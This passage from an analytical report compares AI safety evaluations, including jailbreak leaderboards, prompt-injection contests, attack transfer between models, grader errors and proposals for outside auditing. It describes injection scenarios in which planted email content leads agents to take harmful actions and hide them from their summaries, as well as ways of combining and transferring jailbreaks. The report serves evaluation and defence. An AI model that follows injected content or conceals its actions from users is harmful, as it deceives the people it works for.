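| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The table supports a comparison between OpenAI and Google that neither company's own documents support, because one organization ran the same kind of test on all three models.

Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people attack anonymized models. In the contest that ended on November 27, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contests supply new attacks for the private benchmarks, so the benchmarks are less likely to become outdated than a fixed public list of attacks.

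### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

FAR.AI tested each attack in up to three rounds, separately for each model and each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. An attack passed the first round if it worked on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, and the second if it worked on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI counted it as universal if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the subject. Testing in rounds saved a lot of money because most attacks failed early and never ran on the full set.

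| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok, compared with none in 1,000 against GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. The dollar figures are less reliable because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

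The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against human labels, though it rarely counted a failed attack as a success. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of the requests would be recorded as working on about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The grader missed only 11.4% of successes on hacking requests, but an attack would still have to work on about 85% of those requests to reach the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks.

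FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which it plans to add later. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result of zero, which covers only combinations of common techniques. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum for this reason, and says passing it doesn't guarantee a secure model.

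### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1. The index combines versions of four public test sets, including FORTRESS but not HarmBench or JailbreakBench, with an adversarial test that the company developed. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

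The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. A model that starts refusing more requests of both kinds may therefore score higher, so readers should look at the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. The index can therefore show which product is harder to misuse, but a commercial model may score better because of its filters even if the underlying model is no more robust than an open one.

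If a model does much better on the public sets than on the company's own adversarial test, it may have been trained on public items, or the adversarial test may just be harder.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in two tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red and measures results per query, while Gray Swan's uses 1,810 contest attacks and measures results within 15 attempts. The table shows each result as a failure rate, along with its equivalent in the other test's unit. The conversion assumes that attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

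| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Internal test, converted to 15 attempts | 44% | 3% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, converted to one attempt | 2.1% | 0.6% |

On the same scale, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's test than on Gray Swan's, and Astra did better.

The conversion could account for the difference in GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The formula overestimates when some scenarios are weaker than others, so a failure rate of 3.77% per query could easily correspond to 27% instead of 44%. The same correction would push Astra's internal figure below 3%, even further from 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have been harder for Astra for some reason other than the choice of unit.

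The most likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the internal test used an attacker similar to those Astra was trained against. Gray Swan's attacks came from people in contests held before either model's release. The tests also differ in their scenarios, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled. If those safeguards stopped any of the attacks, the model alone would have done worse than 8.5%.

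The two pairs of results are compatible because they measure robustness to different attackers. Astra can be almost immune to GPT-Red and still fail in one scenario in twelve against a collection of human tricks. Gray Swan's figures are better evidence of how much Astra improved against unfamiliar attackers. Failures per query fell to about an eighteenth in the internal test, while the converted Gray Swan figures suggest a fall to somewhat under a third.

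Both tests rank Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring because the improvement also appeared against attacks that OpenAI's attacker didn't write. But this isn't strong evidence that the tests measure the same thing. Two unrelated tests would put two models in the same order half the time, but five models only once in 120 times. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by publishing both results for every model in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families.

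GPT-5.6 Sol also got very different results on two jailbreak tests. It withstood only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's static set, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks worked on most requests in any subject. OpenAI switched off its production filters and used prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, while FAR.AI tried common techniques on the commercial service. OpenAI's result shows that the model was weak by itself, and FAR.AI's shows that the complete product resisted a common kind of attacker.

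Differences like these make system cards hard to compare across companies. VentureBeat summarized what four companies had published on prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an automated attacker, and its own set of 129 browser environments. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with its internal Connectors test. Equal scores on such different tests wouldn't show that the two models were equally robust.

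### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison by running some of their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters so the tests could run.

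In OpenAI's tests, the ranking depended on the kind of attack, which a single robustness score would not show. The Claude models were about as good as o3, or slightly better, at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it or extract a secret from it, but they were less robust than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks.

OpenAI also found that its automated grader had misjudged some of the jailbreak replies, so part of the measured difference wasn't real. This is a particular risk when a developer tests another company's model, because the developer has usually adjusted its grader to its own models' style and policies. The grader may then mark a reply that follows the other company's policy as a failure. Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in a comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

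Anthropic mostly tested the models with simulated users who asked for harmful help over a conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more often than o3 or the Claude models, often without any elaborate trick. The results therefore partly measure ordinary refusals and don't fully measure resistance to determined attackers.

Neither company could have trained its models on the other's private test items, so the exercise removed one serious weakness of internal tests. But each company still chose which tests to run and what to publish, and each knew its own models much better than the other's. Both warned against reading the results as an exact ranking.

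### Attacks that move between models

Contests also let researchers compare models from different companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and government institutes from the US and Britain. Attacks succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models.

In each scenario, contestants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and contestants had to make it mark an important message as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

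The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt succeeded only if the model's reply also concealed the harmful action, which lowered these rates considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the concealment requirement. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that worries about any unwanted action, hidden or not.

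The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all attempts or only over submissions. Contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten robust models were much more likely to work on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

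Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to beat a well-trained model, and that other models share this weakness. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Skill may also be part of the explanation, since a few strong contestants produced a large share of the successes, and people could adapt a trick that had worked on one model to another.

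An internal benchmark built from attacks that beat a developer's older, weaker models may therefore hardly test its new one. The most useful attacks are those that beat the most robust model available, which may be a competitor's. The origin of the attacks also affects the average transfer rate. Opus 4.5 failed on only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, most of which came from less robust models. A set with more attacks from robust models would have given a higher rate.

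The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the full conversation before the attack and the exact target action. They could also switch freely between models and scenarios. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the models than for predicting how often real agents will be hijacked, and small differences between models may not be meaningful.

### Secrecy and outside checking

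The transfer results strengthen the case for keeping successful attacks private. If Anthropic published every attack that beat its most robust model, those attacks would also work about half the time or more on other companies' models. Those companies would have no say in the decision, and some might take months to respond.

The case for outside checking is also strong, because developers choose the attacker, the grader and the results they publish, and companies have been disclosing less. According to the AI Index report by Stanford HAI (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. The errors in OpenAI's grader emerged in an exercise that two competitors had agreed to publish, whereas readers of an ordinary system card have no way to find such errors.

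Several arrangements give outsiders some ability to check a result without making the attacks public.

In the simplest arrangement, an outside body writes a test, runs it, keeps the items sealed and publishes only the score, as Gray Swan does. This prevents training on the items as long as they stay sealed, but the developer can learn a lot from repeated scores, and a commercial service has to receive the prompts to answer them. The outside body therefore needs a supply of new items. Readers also have to trust it instead of the developer. Gray Swan works with the companies whose models it tests, and after the contest it gave each participating company the attacks on that company's models and on open models. If the 2026 contests had similar terms, OpenAI may have seen attacks related to those in Astra's test.

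Before testing a model, a developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test items and the grader's instructions. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single word. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the developer hadn't removed the hardest items after seeing the score. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the items were hard or whether the model had trained on them.

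Giving auditors access to internal data addresses those questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent experts should verify developers' claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information." An auditor with such access could read the attacks, search the training data for them and regrade a sample of the replies. OpenAI tried a limited version of this when it tested whether someone could retrain one of its models for dangerous uses. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, which would have taken too many resources. OpenAI says it changed its final procedure in response to their feedback.

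Reviewing a sample of replies takes far less work than repeating a test, but very low failure rates are hard to confirm this way. Suppose a test has a failure rate of 0.21%, and an auditor wants to rule out that the grader missed as many failures as it found. To do so with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to check about 1,400 randomly chosen replies and find no mistakes. This is manageable when a program can check for a forbidden action, but it would be a lot of work for experts judging answers about chemistry.

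Access is also of little use if the developer can suppress the findings. SecureBio doesn't allow developers to redact its results to hide poor performance, and it states whether its own redactions affect the conclusions. A developer may have good reason to remove the text of a working attack, but has no safety reason to remove the success rate.

The third approach is to publish the method and withhold the attacks. Gray Swan released the contest's test environment, so other researchers can run their own attacks in the same scenarios. It published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. The full data went to the British and US government institutes. FAR.AI publicly describes its rounds, thresholds and grading errors, and offers an uncensored report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers.

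Publishing the method would improve ordinary system cards the most, because it takes developers little effort and reveals no attacks. A developer could state how many scenarios it used, how many attempts it allowed, whether the filters were on, whether the attacker had helped train the model and how often the grader was wrong. These details would have explained most of the apparent conflicts between GPT-5.6 Sol's results. They wouldn't show whether the developer had run the test honestly, so the developer would still need an auditor for its most important safety claims.

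Outside tests can miss attacks too. Trajectory Labs withheld its Auto Mode scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't train on them, but the scenarios didn't include the kind of attack Rehberger used.
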